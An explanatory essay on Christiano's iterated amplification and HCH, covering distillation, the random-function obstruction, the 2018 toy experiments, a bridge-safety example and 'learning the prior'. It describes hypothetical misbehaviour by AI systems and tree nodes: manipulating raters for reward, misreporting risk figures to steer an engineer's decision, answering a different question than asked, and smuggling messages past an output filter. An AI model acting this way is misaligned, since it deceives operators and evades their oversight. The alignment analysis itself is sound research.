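# Iterated amplification: real-world inputs, the difference from a smarter AI, and value drift

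## What iterated amplification is

Iterated amplification, also called iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), is a proposal for training AI systems on tasks that people can't do themselves and can't judge when an AI does them. In each round, a person answers questions with the help of many copies of the current model. Engineers then train a new model to give the same answers quickly and without help, and this model becomes the helper in the next round. The proposal comes from Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to try to do what their operators want, and later moved to the Alignment Research Center (Filan, 2021).

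*Paul's research agenda FAQ* was written by someone else, but Christiano endorsed it as a reasonable account of his views. It describes the goal as building assistants that can compete with any rival AI and that only ever try to help the people who run them. Such an assistant isn't expected to prevent wars or settle philosophy by itself. According to the FAQ, it might bring benefits similar to those of a team of 1,000 competent people working for ten years, but sooner and at much lower cost.

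### Where human judgement runs out

To train a model, engineers need some way to score what it does. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where this score, called the training signal, can come from. In Go, a short program can compute the score by checking who won. No program can score how well a car is driving, but a person can demonstrate good driving or rate it. Neither a program nor a person can provide the signal for economic policy or the security of a large computer network, because one person cannot do the job or take in enough of it to rate someone else's attempt.

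One way around this is to wait for results, but that is slow. Someone comparing two transit system designs by their long-term health would wait ten years for each data point. The usual alternative is a short-term proxy such as user satisfaction, which is easy to measure and often correlates with real benefit. But a model trained hard enough to raise user satisfaction may learn to keep up false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

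Human ratings can be a weak signal well before tasks get that hard. Researchers at Anthropic trained a reward model (a model that scores another model's answers) without any human labels, using labels that an algorithm had chosen partly for their consistency with one another. It beat its human-supervised counterpart on RewardBench, a public test for reward models. But the training data came from ordinary assistant work, which people can at least read, so the result probably reflects noise in human labels more than the difficulty of tasks beyond human ability.

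Iterated amplification is meant for tasks too large for a person to handle directly. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) says the method assumes that a person can split a task into clearly smaller parts and can do the smallest parts unaided. For example, "Defend this collection of servers and routers" splits into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and ways the two might interact. After many more splits, one question might be whether a line in a log file looks suspicious, which a person can answer.

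### The loop

One line captures the procedure:

A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n]))

H is the human. A[n] is the model after n rounds of training, and A[0] is the model at the start, which might answer at random or already imitate H fairly well. Amplify(H, A[n]) is the slow step, in which H receives a question, asks copies of A[n] sub-questions, reads the replies and writes an answer. Distil is a training run that uses the output of the slow step to produce A[n+1], a fast model that answers in a similar way without H or the sub-questions.

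Christiano's 2016 example is the question of whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water. When a person asks the model this directly, it replies that it does not know. The person then asks how to quantify solubility, and the model replies that one measures how much of a substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. The person asks how much salt dissolves in a litre, then how much sugar, and the model answers 360 grams and 2 kilograms. The person divides the second figure by the first and answers that sugar is about six times more soluble.

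None of the three replies contains the comparison. The model had the figures and the definition but could not combine them, so the person supplied the plan and the last step. Distillation then trains the next model on this question and answer, along with many others, until that model can make such comparisons in one step. In the following round, the person can treat such a comparison as a single sub-question of a harder question.

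The gain in each round can be small. Christiano and colleagues require only that several copies directed by a person do somewhat better than one copy alone, and they count even a "10% better" group as a useful teacher. The copies don't have to work at the same time, which helps with problems that are hard to work on in parallel. Christiano and colleagues also say the copies avoid the office politics of a human team, because training shapes each copy only to solve the problem it is given.

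The loop needs distillation because the work per question would otherwise grow exponentially with the number of rounds. Suppose every answer takes three sub-questions. Without distillation, each round multiplies the work by three, so after ten rounds a single question leads to 3¹⁰, or 59,049, questions at the bottom level. With distillation, the tenth round still takes only one person and three calls to a model.

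Christiano's *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017) compares iterated amplification to DeepMind's Go program. AlphaGo Zero pairs a neural network that suggests moves with a slow search that improves on the suggestions (amplification), and training then teaches the network to predict what the search will choose (distillation). The rules of Go determine who has won, but iterated amplification has no such outside score. Its goal exists only in how the person splits questions and weighs the replies. For example, whether one transit design is better than another depends partly on how much disruption during construction one will accept for shorter waits later, and the model has to learn such judgements along with the skill.

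### HCH, the idealised limit

If distillation lost nothing and the rounds never stopped, the result would be what Christiano calls HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". He defines it by imagining a man named Hugh with a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a perfect imitation of himself, which can consult another, and so on without end.

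The definition sounds circular, but one can reach it from the loop by substitution. Let A[0] be a model that returns a blank whatever the question, and let distillation be perfect, so that A[n+1] simply equals Amplify(H, A[n]). Then:

- A[1] = Amplify(H, blank), which is the person working alone.
- A[2] = Amplify(H, A[1]), which is the person with access to copies of the person working alone.
- A[3] = Amplify(H, A[2]), which is the person with access to copies of the person, each of whom has further copies to ask.

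At every step, an expression containing only H replaces the model on the right-hand side, so the result after any number of rounds is a tree of copies of one person. If each copy asks k questions, the tree behind A[n] has 1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ⁻¹ copies, or 2ⁿ − 1 when each asks two. Each copy, called a node, is a short-lived imitation of the person that receives one question, may ask a few of its own, answers, and then ends. HCH is the tree with no bottom level. Amplifying it again changes nothing, so Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes HCH as the fixed point of amplification.

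These trees get large quickly. A reader asked Christiano what a tree with ten levels could achieve if every node had a day to think and could ask ten questions. That tree has about 1.1 billion nodes, so the work would take one person about three million years. Christiano guessed that it might get from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, at least if nodes could pass each other pointers to large stored objects as well as words. He added that most people were less optimistic. The guess is bold because no node has more than a day to understand anything. Christiano later came to use "HCH" for a stronger version, in which nodes can also talk to one another directly and write to a shared memory.

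Nobody can build HCH. Hubinger notes that imitation would reach it only with infinite training data, an infinitely large model and unlimited training time. Engineers can instead train an approximation, in which an ordinary learning algorithm predicts what the person would say after consulting other predictions of the same kind. Errors can enter at every level. The approximation can be no more capable than the learning algorithm it uses, and when Christiano introduced the idea, he did not know whether it would be as capable.

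The trained model also need not contain a tree. Christiano and colleagues use a single level of splitting at each training step and then discard the structure, so the network can learn a quite different route to the answer, including one that doesn't divide the problem at all. They count this as an advantage because solving a problem in separate pieces is often much less efficient. But an argument that the tree of people is trustworthy applies to the model only to the extent that the model's answers match the tree's. *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a set of research plans, treats imperfect distillation as normal. One remedy it proposes is to choose when to rely on the fast model and when to fall back on the slow amplified one.

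### Imitation or approval

"Train a new model on the amplified answers" can mean two things. Under imitation, the new model learns to give the same answer as the person and the helpers. Under approval, the new model proposes its own answer, the person and the helpers rate it, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) makes highly rated answers more likely.

HCH is the limit only when the model is trained by imitation. When it is trained on approval, the tree also contains models, because between each person and the next there is a model trained toward whatever answer gets the highest rating. If a wrong answer impresses the raters more than the right one, training will tend to produce it. The person could write their own answer first and then rate how close the model's answer is to it. But they would still see the model's answer before rating it, and a persuasive answer may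 change what they count as close.

Imitation becomes a problem when the amplified group can do things that the network is too small to reproduce. A near copy of an answer can be worthless, as when a proof has one wrong line. Training on the group's approval instead lets the network look for an answer that it can produce and that the group will still recognise as good.

The 2018 paper used imitation, but Christiano and colleagues suspected that many important applications would use the amplified system to supply a reward. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* treats it as a common misconception that the method consists of repeated rounds of imitation. In its account, imitation mainly gets the new model started. Most of the case for safety rests on rewards for actions that the overseers approve of in the short term, together with occasional thorough audits in which the model has to explain its actions.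 The audits are supposed to work because the new model, though stronger than the old one, is still weaker than the amplified version of the old one.

That argument assumes that a model's account of its own reasoning is honest and that people can follow it. Christiano's FAQ does not guarantee the first and lists the second as a major open problem. The claim that iterated amplification is safe because "it is only people consulting people" therefore applies to the imitation version, but the version in the FAQ needs a different defence.

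### Explicit reasoning and learned intuition

A cook who has made the same soup for thirty years tastes it and adds a pinch of salt. If someone asks why she added that much, she can't explain it well, because her brain stores what she knows in a form she can't write down. A beginner with a recipe measures the stock, reads how many grams of salt each litre needs, and multiplies. The beginner is slower and probably makes worse soup, but anyone can check the calculation, and one person could measure while another multiplies.

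The beginner reasons explicitly, in steps on paper that another person could read and check, while the cook relies on intuition. A trained neural network, whose knowledge lies in millions or billions of numerical weights, is more like the cook. Amplification breaks a judgement into explicit steps. In the transit example, separate copies of the model estimate the costs and the effects on different groups of riders, where a single copy would have made what Christiano and colleagues call a "snap judgment". Distillation then trains the result back into the weights, so the next round starts from a model with better intuitions. Each copy still uses plenty of intuition within its own small task, especially in deciding what to ask. The approach relies on the hypothesis, called factored cognition, that hard thinking can be divided into tasks of that size.

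### From blog posts to a paper

Christiano defined HCH in a January 2016 post. That October he set out amplification, which he had earlier called "bootstrapping" and "policy amplification", as a general problem. At the time he thought it was less tractable than his other research problems and better suited to philosophically inclined researchers than to people in machine learning, and he was not promoting it as an engineering project.

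Two years later, iterated amplification had become a small engineering project. The October 2018 paper tested the loop on five toy algorithmic tasks, with a hand-written program in place of the human, and OpenAI described the idea as being in its very early stages. Ought, a non-profit, set out to gather evidence on whether people can split up hard questions in this way. By 2020 the proposal had several variants, and five of the eleven schemes in Hubinger's survey have "amplification" in their names.

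### Inputs, difference and drift

In Christiano's example, the person and the copies of the model already had two solubility figures available. In general, someone has to have measured such things, and thinking harder does not replace the measurement. How do facts about the world get into the reasoning, and how do its answers affect the world?

It is also unclear whether iterated amplification, if it produces a great deal of human-style thought at high speed, would reach different conclusions from an AI that was simply faster or more capable, and whether those conclusions would be better or worse.

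The third difficulty is that values could drift over many rounds. Each model learns from a system built out of the previous model, and the values in the process come from people, who change their minds and can be talked into things. A change too small to notice in one round might be large after a hundred. It is an open question what would stop the drift from growing, and how anyone would tell whether the values had been corrupted or improved.

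## How facts about the world reach the reasoning

A tree of questions takes in facts about the world through whatever its nodes can read, remember or measure, and it can affect the world when someone acts on its answers. Either can happen without the other. A tree whose nodes have a thousand sensors might produce a number that nobody reads. Without any sensors, a tree might still write advice that leads someone to close a road.

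Suppose a city engineer wants to know, "Is this bridge safe today?" She could ask a sealed tree, whose nodes receive only those five words. She could ask a tree whose nodes can also read logs from sensors on the bridge. Or she could ask a tree whose nodes can send out an inspector and wait for the report.

### What a sealed tree can know

In the tree that Christiano defines in *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), every node is a copy of a man named Hugh. The tree receives no input except the question, so the only facts available are those in the question's wording and in Hugh's memory. Adding more copies does not add to these facts, because every copy starts with the same memories.

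Hugh may know how steel fatigues and how much lorries weigh, and the nodes can combine such facts to work out how fast a crack would grow, but they can't find out whether the bridge has one. Suppose Hugh knows that one in 1,000 bridges of this age and type has a dangerous crack (an invented figure, like the others for this bridge). The best estimate of the risk is then 0.1%, and a tree ten times larger would give the same estimate.

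Information theory has an exact statement of this limit, the data-processing inequality. Let S be the state of the bridge, D everything that reaches the nodes, and A their answer. Then

I(S; A) ≤ I(S; D)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. More thinking can bring the left side up towards the right, because a careful reader gets more out of the same data than a hurried one. It can't raise the right side.

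Facts also have to enter at some node. Suppose Hugh passes every engineering question to the next copy unchanged and repeats the reply. Then the definition of HCH is satisfied if every copy answers "yes", and also if every copy answers "no". When a reader asked whether HCH might have many solutions, some of them weird, Christiano agreed that it does if the chain of questions never ends. He added that ruling out a bad solution would take work. So a useful tree needs nodes where Hugh stops asking and uses something he knows or can look up.

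### Four ways in

A question can come with many facts about the world. Christiano and colleagues separate a short question from its context, the body of facts that it concerns. Their example is a hundred-page design document and a question about its largest risks. No one has to read the whole document. Each person looks at a small part and passes narrower questions to others, until the questions concern isolated facts, although someone who sees only one page may miss how another page changes it.

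Memory is the second channel. If Hugh wrongly believes that workers reinforced the bridge in 2019, every copy of him believes it too, so consulting another copy won't expose the error the way consulting a committee of different people could. In a trained system, the starting model supplies its own stock of facts. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* discusses starting from a question-answering system trained on all of Wikipedia. Such a system would know far more than Hugh about bridge design, though some of that knowledge would be stored in network weights and hard to put into words. It would know no more than he does about the current condition of this bridge.

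Shared memory lets nodes use facts that are too large to fit in a message. The message can instead contain a pointer, a label that stands for an object of any size in the shared memory. One commenter on Christiano's post noted that without shared memory, separate branches might prove the same lemma thousands of times.

A sensor that takes ten readings a second produces 864,000 a day. A node who needs the highest strain of the day sees only a label for the log, say [blue], and asks two copies to each find the highest value in one half of [blue]. They split their halves in the same way. Twenty halvings are enough to reach single readings, and the copies then pass the maximum back up without anyone having read the whole log. This takes about 1.7 million nodes with a few operations each, well within the budget of a billion operations that Christiano gives as an example in one detailed design.

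In that design, stored messages never change. A node that sorts a list gets a pointer to a new list and the old list stays the same, so no node can alter another's data. The bridge's condition does change, so each strain reading needs a timestamp. Without one, a node may use an old reading to answer a question about the strain today.

The FAQ also relies on shared memory to explain how people who don't know calculus could together build a rocket. It suggests that the knowledge would accumulate in the shared memory while the people acted as workers, "much like ants in an ant colony", but it admits to being somewhat confused about how this would go. Nodes could in principle derive calculus from nothing, but even if this worked, someone would still have to test the rocket's engine.

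Current facts about the world can therefore enter a tree only through tools and sensors, unless the person asking includes them in the question. Christiano's general definition of amplification allows for tools and sensors, because the amplified process receives an observation, returns an action, receives the next observation, and so on. A sensor log is an observation. Ordering an inspection is an action, and the inspection report is the next observation.

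For the bridge, the log changes the answer a good deal. Let the sensors raise an alarm on 90% of bridges with a dangerous crack and on 2% of sound ones, and let the alarm be on today. By Bayes' rule, the risk is

(0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.02) ≈ 4.3%

which is more than forty times the sealed tree's figure. The extra nodes that a larger sealed tree would have supplied contribute nothing to this. One bit from the bridge does all the work.

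### A policy from data to behaviour

Iterated amplification adds more thought in each round but never adds a measurement. Christiano doesn't consider this a refutation, because he never expected the method to supply facts. In the discussion under *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, a critique by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, Christiano wrote that everyone already knew amplification would not encode empirical knowledge without contact with the world. The aim was to converge on a good policy for handling data as it comes in, which he described as a map from data to behaviour. The operator should then give that map all the data it needs.

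What the model learns from distillation depends on whether the training examples include the relevant facts. Suppose an example pairs only the question "Is this bridge safe?" with the answer "yes". A model that learns this will keep saying yes after a crack appears. If the example also includes the bridge's log, the model can learn how to read logs, a skill it can use next year or on another bridge. Christiano is happy for the process to lose what the person happened to know, as long as it keeps the method.

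On his view, it also isn't enough to object that a person knows something the tree doesn't. He asks whether a tree of people who had never learned a given task, but had access to the data, could still reach arbitrarily sophisticated behaviour. That is a hard question about reasoning that adding sensors won't answer.

Yudkowsky's general complaint was that Christiano's replies tended to answer one difficulty in a way that might make others worse, and that he could see no concrete set-up in which everything worked at once. The data channel is a fair test of this complaint, because it supplies facts the tree lacks but also admits material that the operators did not write. Another critic of HCH pointed out that a hostile AI outside the tree could search for a message that looks innocent but triggers something harmful when nodes process it. A sealed tree is safe from this as long as nobody hostile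 writes the question. Any AI that reads outside data runs a similar risk, so this isn't an objection to iterated amplification in particular, but an argument that the sealed tree is safe can't simply be applied to the open one.

### The random-function obstruction

People may hold some knowledge in a form that no amount of consultation can extract. Christiano gave an extreme example in his October 2016 post on amplification, and later credited Wei Dai, a frequent critic of the proposal, with pointing out the argument. He calls such a limit an obstruction. It divides the possible models into a lower and an upper group, so that amplifying a model from the lower group never produces one as good as any in the upper group.

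Suppose Hugh's brain contains a random function f that assigns 0 or 1 to every string of bits. The only way to find the value for a string is to read it to Hugh at one bit per second, after which he gives the value. Because f is random, its value on one string gives no hint about its value on another.

Now let amplification allow Hugh N seconds per question.

1. In N seconds Hugh can take in at most N bits. Anything he contributes in one sitting could therefore come from a table that lists f for strings of up to N bits.
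2. The starting model, A[0], returns a blank and needs no table.
3. If A[n] needs nothing from Hugh's brain beyond that table, then neither does Amplify(H, A[n]), which consists of Hugh for N seconds and copies of A[n]. Perfect distillation adds nothing, so A[n+1] needs no more than the table either.
4. By induction, no round ever gets past the table. It doesn't contain the value of f on a string of N+1 bits, so on such a string the model can only guess, and it will be right half the time.

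With N = 3, the table only covers strings of up to three bits. To find f(1010), a node might split the string and give "10" to each of two copies, but knowing f(10) doesn't help it find f(1010). One Hugh with four seconds can therefore answer a question that an infinite tree of three-second Hughs cannot. Christiano's own limit was a day, or 86,400 seconds, so the same problem would still arise, but only for much longer strings.

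How much this matters depends on what f contains. If it is noise, nobody loses anything, since other random bits would do as well.

If f encodes what Hugh values, Christiano thinks the loss is bearable. Even a very clever questioner might need more than a day with someone to find out what they care about. But a model could manage for a time on basic preferences: people don't want anything terrible to happen, they want to stay in control of what they build, and they don't want to fall behind competitors. It could learn the finer points later. Until then, he concedes, it would lack a nuanced idea of what people consider terrible, so it would have to be especially conservative or risk doing something terrible. One reader replied that this gap could be catastrophic, because computers think faster than people and formal control might not help in time. The reader has a point, since a model trying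 to avoid terrible outcomes could still cause one it didn't recognize as terrible.

Christiano considers the worst case to be the one where f encodes how to act effectively, such as how to make accurate predictions. A model without f could then lose to a rival that has it. For example, a bridge inspector with thirty years' experience can hear from a hammer blow whether a rivet is loose, but only after a morning of getting used to the sound of that bridge. If each node lasts an hour, no tree of her copies has her judgement.

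Unlike f, though, her skill came from working on bridges. In his later discussion, Christiano accepts that a tree can't recover this kind of ability from the person. He says it has to redo the learning from scratch, using data from the world when the skill depends on facts about the world. Anyone with a hammer and a microphone can record loose rivets, whereas a truly random f exists only in Hugh's head. The obstruction is therefore decisive against a sealed tree but much weaker against one with instruments and time, although its nodes may have to repeat a good part of those thirty years.

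### The 2018 experiments

In the first experiments on iterated amplification, by contrast, every fact was in the context. Christiano and colleagues trained a small neural network on five toy tasks, and the program that stood in for the person contained only rules for splitting each kind of question.

The program could get facts by asking what the paper calls primitive questions. These are lookups that return the correct answer immediately, without going to the network.

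| Puzzle | Facts in the context | Permitted lookups | Calls to the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated shuffling | A reordering of up to 64 items | Where one item goes | 7,000 |
| Chained definitions | Up to 64 variables, some defined through others, and a table for combining values | One definition, or one entry in the table | 6,000 |
| Wildcard sums | A value of −1, 0 or 1 for each string of six bits | The value for one string | 10,000 |
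| Shortest path | A network of up to 64 points and 128 one-way links | A random neighbour, or whether a link joins two points | 24,000 |
| Finding a label | Separate trees of up to 64 points in total, with one labelled point in each | A random neighbour, whether two points are connected, or a point's label | 20,000 |

In the wildcard puzzle, a question might ask for the sum of the values of all 16 strings that match 0\*\*1\*\*, where each star can be 0 or 1. The program replaces the first star with 0 and then with 1, which gives the smaller questions 00\*1\*\* and 01\*1\*\*. It then adds the two answers. After four such splits, no stars are left and a lookup gives each string's value.

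At the start the network answers at random, so the program gets useless replies to most of its questions. But when only one star remains, two lookups and an addition are enough, so the network gets correct examples to learn from. Once the network can handle one star, the program's answers to questions with two stars start to be correct. All the reliable information comes from lookups, and it reaches harder questions as the network improves, without anyone supplying the correct sums for those questions.

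The network reads in all the facts at once and then answers a batch of questions about them. The program is never given the whole context, so the learner and its teacher get their facts in different ways. The experimenters drew new contexts at random throughout training. Memorising one context would not help the network with the next, so it had to learn how to get from facts to answers, which is a small-scale version of Christiano's policy from data to behaviour.

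The experiments compared amplification with ordinary supervised learning, in which the network is trained on the true answers. Amplification learned all five puzzles with, at worst, a modest slowdown, and used about twice as much computation per question. Supervised learning needed tens of millions of examples with true answers, while amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the program, because a second network soon learned to imitate how the program split questions and took over most of its work.

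That saving is impressive, but it covers only expert time. The count excludes lookups, which take no effort here. On a real bridge, a lookup may mean closing a lane and sending someone up with an ultrasound probe.

The experiments also left out difficulties that matter for the bridge. Each context contained every fact that the question required, no lookup was wrong or late, and no answer altered the facts. The network therefore never had to detect that a measurement was missing or decide whether one was worth its cost. The program could return a question mark when the replies it received were inconsistent or inconclusive, but the fault then lay in the network's answers, since no facts were missing.

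Christiano and colleagues say that their results don't show whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks, or whether a network could learn the messy splits that people would use. They also chose puzzles for which a program can compute the right answer, so that they could check the results. In their announcement for OpenAI, Christiano and Amodei said that later versions would probably include feedback from humans. The 2018 results show only that, given complete and reliable facts and a known way to split the question, the loop can learn to use those facts without ever seeing a correct final answer.

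### When measuring beats thinking

Outside such puzzles, the facts are rarely complete. Some critics consider this the main bottleneck for HCH. They argue that reasoning can't make up for missing evidence, and that even where it could in principle, getting the evidence often takes far less effort. For example, the nodes might simulate decades of traffic and weather to estimate where the bridge has cracked, when one person with a torch could do better in an afternoon.

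Chaotic systems, such as the weather, make this worse because small measurement errors grow until they swamp the forecast. If errors double every day, an instrument ten times as precise adds about 3.3 days of forecast at the same accuracy, since 2 to the power 3.3 is about 10. Once the nodes have made full use of the readings, further thought doesn't extend the forecast. So even the tree with logs may not be able to usefully predict whether the bridge will be safe in a particular storm next month.

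The critics are right about the sealed tree, but nodes that lack evidence can ask for it, and reasoning is well suited to deciding what to ask for. After the alarm, the tree with logs can only estimate the risk at 4.3%. Nodes in the third tree can compare the available tests and choose, say, an ultrasound inspection that finds 95% of dangerous cracks and gives a false alarm on 1% of sound bridges. If its errors are independent of the sensors' errors, a positive result raises the risk to about 81% and a clear one lowers it to about 0.23%. Either result is far more useful to the engineer than having another million nodes analyze the old log.

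This reply works, but it gives up part of the tree's advantage, which is that copies of a model take few resources to run and don't interfere with each other. Separate branches can prove the same lemma thousands of times, but they can also order thousands of identical inspections of the same bridge, so someone has to keep a common record and ration the requests. There is also a delay. In Christiano's definition of amplification, the next observation arrives as soon as the process submits an action, but an inspector may need a week.

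Training has the same problem. If the slow amplified process needs a fresh inspection for each training example, the examples will arrive about as slowly as real-world results, and avoiding that wait was one reason to propose amplification. Engineers could train the model on old inspection records instead. It would then learn to interpret reports but get less practice choosing inspections, because the records only show what earlier inspectors decided to look at.

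### The "42" example

So far the nodes have only tried to answer their questions. But a node who knows about the world may also care about it, and nothing in HCH requires them to answer.

One critic of the proposal illustrated this with a deliberately contrived case. Hugh is asked "What is the capital of France?", but he knows that answering "42" will save the world and that any other answer will doom it. A decent person in his position would answer 42. HCH returns what Hugh would return, so it also answers 42, and it fails at the task because it has copied his values correctly.

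In a less exotic case, the engineer asks the tree that has the logs how long the bridge's main span is, and a node notices that the strain readings have been climbing all night. "Close the bridge" is a good answer in the ordinary sense, and few people would complain about it. In the critic's more realistic case, an accurate answer to the operator's question would do some good, but answering a different question would do a thousand times as much. If the nodes care most about the good they can do, they will answer the better question, and may get to the operator's only after many others.

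The problem is more awkward when the helpful output is false. In the third tree, the risk after a clear inspection is 0.23%. If a collapse is 1,000 times as bad as a needless closure, a node who wants the best outcome will prefer closure whenever the risk is above 0.1%. When asked whether the bridge is safe, such a node may say no while believing that it is almost certainly sound. Asking for a probability doesn't solve this, because a node who expects the engineer to ignore 0.23% has the same motive to report 5%.

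Hugh's honesty, which a defender could cite, may not prevent this. He had an ordinary person's resources when he agreed to take part, but in the tree he can draw on millions of hours of thought. The critic compares predicting his behavior there to predicting what someone will do with a trillion dollars from what they do without it. Even if his values stay the same, he may choose different plans to serve them. A rulebook that tells nodes to stick to the question gives only limited protection, because the model may face stronger reasons to break the rule than any in the training data, and the data doesn't determine what it will do then.

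The writer whose account of HCH the critic was answering offered another defence, which is that the tree doesn't need to be wise at first. A meek tree that works on whatever people ask, even when they ask the wrong thing, could help researchers design something better. The critic agreed that this would be useful but saw no argument that the method produces it. The case for trusting HCH is that it does what the person would do. A meek tree would have to stay on the task even when the person would depart from it, so the case for trusting it would need another basis.

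A filter that blocks off-topic outputs also doesn't change what the nodes want. If the filter accepts only city names, a Hugh who needs to convey "42" will look for a way to encode it in city names.

These arguments apply most strongly to imitation. The FAQ describes the occupant of each box as an assistant trained to be helpful and to defer to its operators, and warns against picturing a human there. Whether such an assistant sends "42" depends on what its training rewarded, and overseers who wanted the capital of France would presumably have given "42" a low score. This protection fails if the overseers also come to believe that "42" saves the world.

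The way facts enter the tree affects how often a node has reason to do something other than answer its question. A node in a sealed tree has only its memory and the question, so it will seldom have grounds to think that some other output would do more good. Sensor logs supply such grounds, and the power to order inspections lets a node look for more. These logs and inspections are also what make the answer about the bridge useful.

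Strictly speaking, HCH takes in text and returns whatever text the person would choose to send, given what they know and want. It answers a question only when the person would choose to answer it. For most questions about solubility or bridges they would, so HCH can be described as a system that answers questions. That description fails when the stakes are high and the nodes know it, which is also when the person asking most needs to know whether the reply reports what the nodes believe or is meant to influence what happens.

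## Using what a network learns from data but people cannot state

Suppose engineers train a neural network on a million recordings of hammer blows, each labeled by whether the rivet was loose. The network might judge rivets better than an inspector with thirty years' experience, even though nobody could write down what distinguishes a loose one. A tree of people can play the same recordings, but if no person can hear or describe the difference, the tree may be worse at judging rivets than the model it is supposed to supervise. Unlike the random function in Hugh's brain, this knowledge comes from data that a rival can also use, so a tree that can't use the knowledge falls behind.

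### Inaccessible information

Christiano calls such knowledge inaccessible information. He counts a fact as accessible if people can check it directly, or if a model trained on checkable facts also reports it correctly. People can check a prediction of what Alice will say next, but they can't directly check a claim about what she is thinking. A model that predicts her words well probably has some representation of her thoughts, but its training doesn't teach it to describe them.

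Alex Flint gives a plainer case in his *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information*. He imagines a world that has machine learning but not Newtonian mechanics, where people train a network on a few hundred days of planetary positions. The network predicts the planets' positions accurately many days ahead, but anyone who wants to know why the planets move as they do has only its weights to examine.

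Christiano worries about this because of competition. Suppose one AI pursues something easy to measure, such as the number of paperclips in the world, while another is meant to help people flourish. The first can use everything in its network to compare plans. The second has to tell whether a plan leaves people in a good position, which depends on factors such as which technologies will matter and whether someone is manipulating those people. He compares it to a company that makes every decision by A/B tests (trials comparing two versions) on easily checked metrics. The company would let its code become unmaintainable and use up its customers' goodwill, because the tests don't measure either one.

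He concluded that amplification probably could not solve alignment on its own, because the tree would never produce some of the knowledge in a rival model. He thought the same of debate, a related method in which two models argue in front of a human judge. A month later he proposed a fix.

### Searching for notes that people can use

*Learning the prior* (Christiano, 2020) sets out the repair, starting with forecasting. Let D be a large set of past questions with known answers, and D′ a set of questions about the coming years. The standard approach is to fit a network to D and run it on D′. Many different patterns may fit D equally well, and which one the network learns depends on details of the training method, such as a bias toward small weights. The network may learn a pattern that no sensible person would trust for forecasting.

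D contains billions of examples, too many for a person to study before making the forecasts, so Christiano proposes an automated search for z, a few pages of background claims that would have led a reader to predict the past well. These pages might include models for extrapolating trends and rough estimates such as "R0 is uniform between 2 and 3", where R0 is the number of people each infected person infects.

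Beth Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, explains a simplified version. The search looks for the z with the highest value of

log P_H(z) + Σ log P_H(yᵢ | xᵢ, z)

H is a person. P_H(z) is the prior, the probability H gives z before seeing D. Each xᵢ is a question in D, and yᵢ is its known answer. P_H(yᵢ | xᵢ, z) is the probability H would give that answer after reading the question and assuming z is true, and Σ sums the terms over all the examples.

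If the examples are independent given z, then by Bayes' rule this total equals, up to a constant, the logarithm of the probability that H should assign to z after studying all of D. The search therefore does the updating that H does not have time to do, and H considers only one example at a time.

As an algorithm, it goes like this:

1. People judge how plausible various candidates for z are, and how plausible an answer is if a given z is true. In practice they compare two options, because hardly anyone can put a number on the probability of a page of text. Two networks learn to predict these judgements.
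2. A search uses the two networks to look for a z with a high score.
3. As the search moves on to new kinds of z, people judge some of those as well, and engineers retrain both networks.
4. People read the winning z and answer a random sample of the questions in D′. A third network learns to predict their answers and then handles the rest of D′.

The third network never has to generalize to a new kind of question, because its training sample and the questions it later answers both come from D′. People generalize from D to D′, using z.

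This only ensures good answers on average. Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out in a comment that a network could still, very rarely, give a catastrophic answer. Say people answer N questions for training and the network then answers 10N more. If it gives a catastrophic answer once in 10N questions on average, it has about a 90% chance of getting through training without one, and about a 63% chance of giving at least one afterwards. Christiano agreed that rare failures need a separate fix. He added that without something like z, engineers would not even know enough to tell whether a given behaviour was good or bad.

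### Huskies on snow

In Barnes's example, every husky in the labelled photos stands on snow, but some in the new photos stand on grass. A network might learn that white pixels in the lower half of a picture mean "husky". That rule works perfectly on the labelled photos but fails on new photos of huskies on grass.

The following invented numbers illustrate how the score deals with this. D contains 100 dog photos. The rule "snow means husky" gets all of them right. A rule about the shape of the dog's face gets two wrong, perhaps because the dogs have turned their heads. Whichever rule people adopt, they assign 95% probability to its prediction and 5% to the alternative. Before seeing any photos, they consider the face-shape rule 10,000 times as plausible as the snow rule.

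| | Snow rule | Face-shape rule |
|---|---|---|
| Photos right and wrong | 100 and 0 | 98 and 2 |
| Sum of log probabilities | 100 × ln 0.95 = −5.13 | 98 × ln 0.95 + 2 × ln 0.05 = −11.02 |
| Log prior, with the snow rule set to 0 | 0 | ln 10,000 = 9.21 |
| Score | −5.13 | −1.81 |

The two rules do equally well on 98 photos, so those photos don't favour either rule. On each of the other two, the snow rule gave the correct answer a probability of 95% and the face-shape rule gave it 5%, a ratio of 19 to 1. The data alone therefore favour the snow rule by 19², or 361 to 1. Dividing the prior odds of 10,000 to 1 for face shape by 361 leaves odds of about 28 to 1 for face shape. The face-shape rule goes into z, and people who read it will recognise a husky on grass.

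A prior this strong can outweigh three misses but not four. With four, the data would favour the snow rule by 19⁴, or 130,321 to 1, and it would still be favoured by about 13 to 1 after including the prior. So another 100 photos with the same error rate would reverse the result. A better description of huskies that also covered the missed photos could score higher than both rules, but only if the search found it and someone could put it into words.

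### When z is too long to read

A page of notes may be enough for dogs, but z might have to be the size of a library to hold what a large network learns from billions of examples. Christiano thought it could be many orders of magnitude larger than the network. No single person can say how plausible such a large z is or what it implies, so the amplified group has to supply both probabilities in the score. Its nodes can split up z just as they would a hundred-page design document. With debate, two models would argue about what follows from z and quote short passages to the judge.

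Such a z may be too long to write down. A network could instead represent a text of trillions of words by producing the word at any requested position. Christiano expects flat text to work badly and prefers a hierarchy, in which each object unpacks into slightly simpler ones until a person can read the pieces. The search would then be over a compact set of numbers that determines the whole hierarchy.

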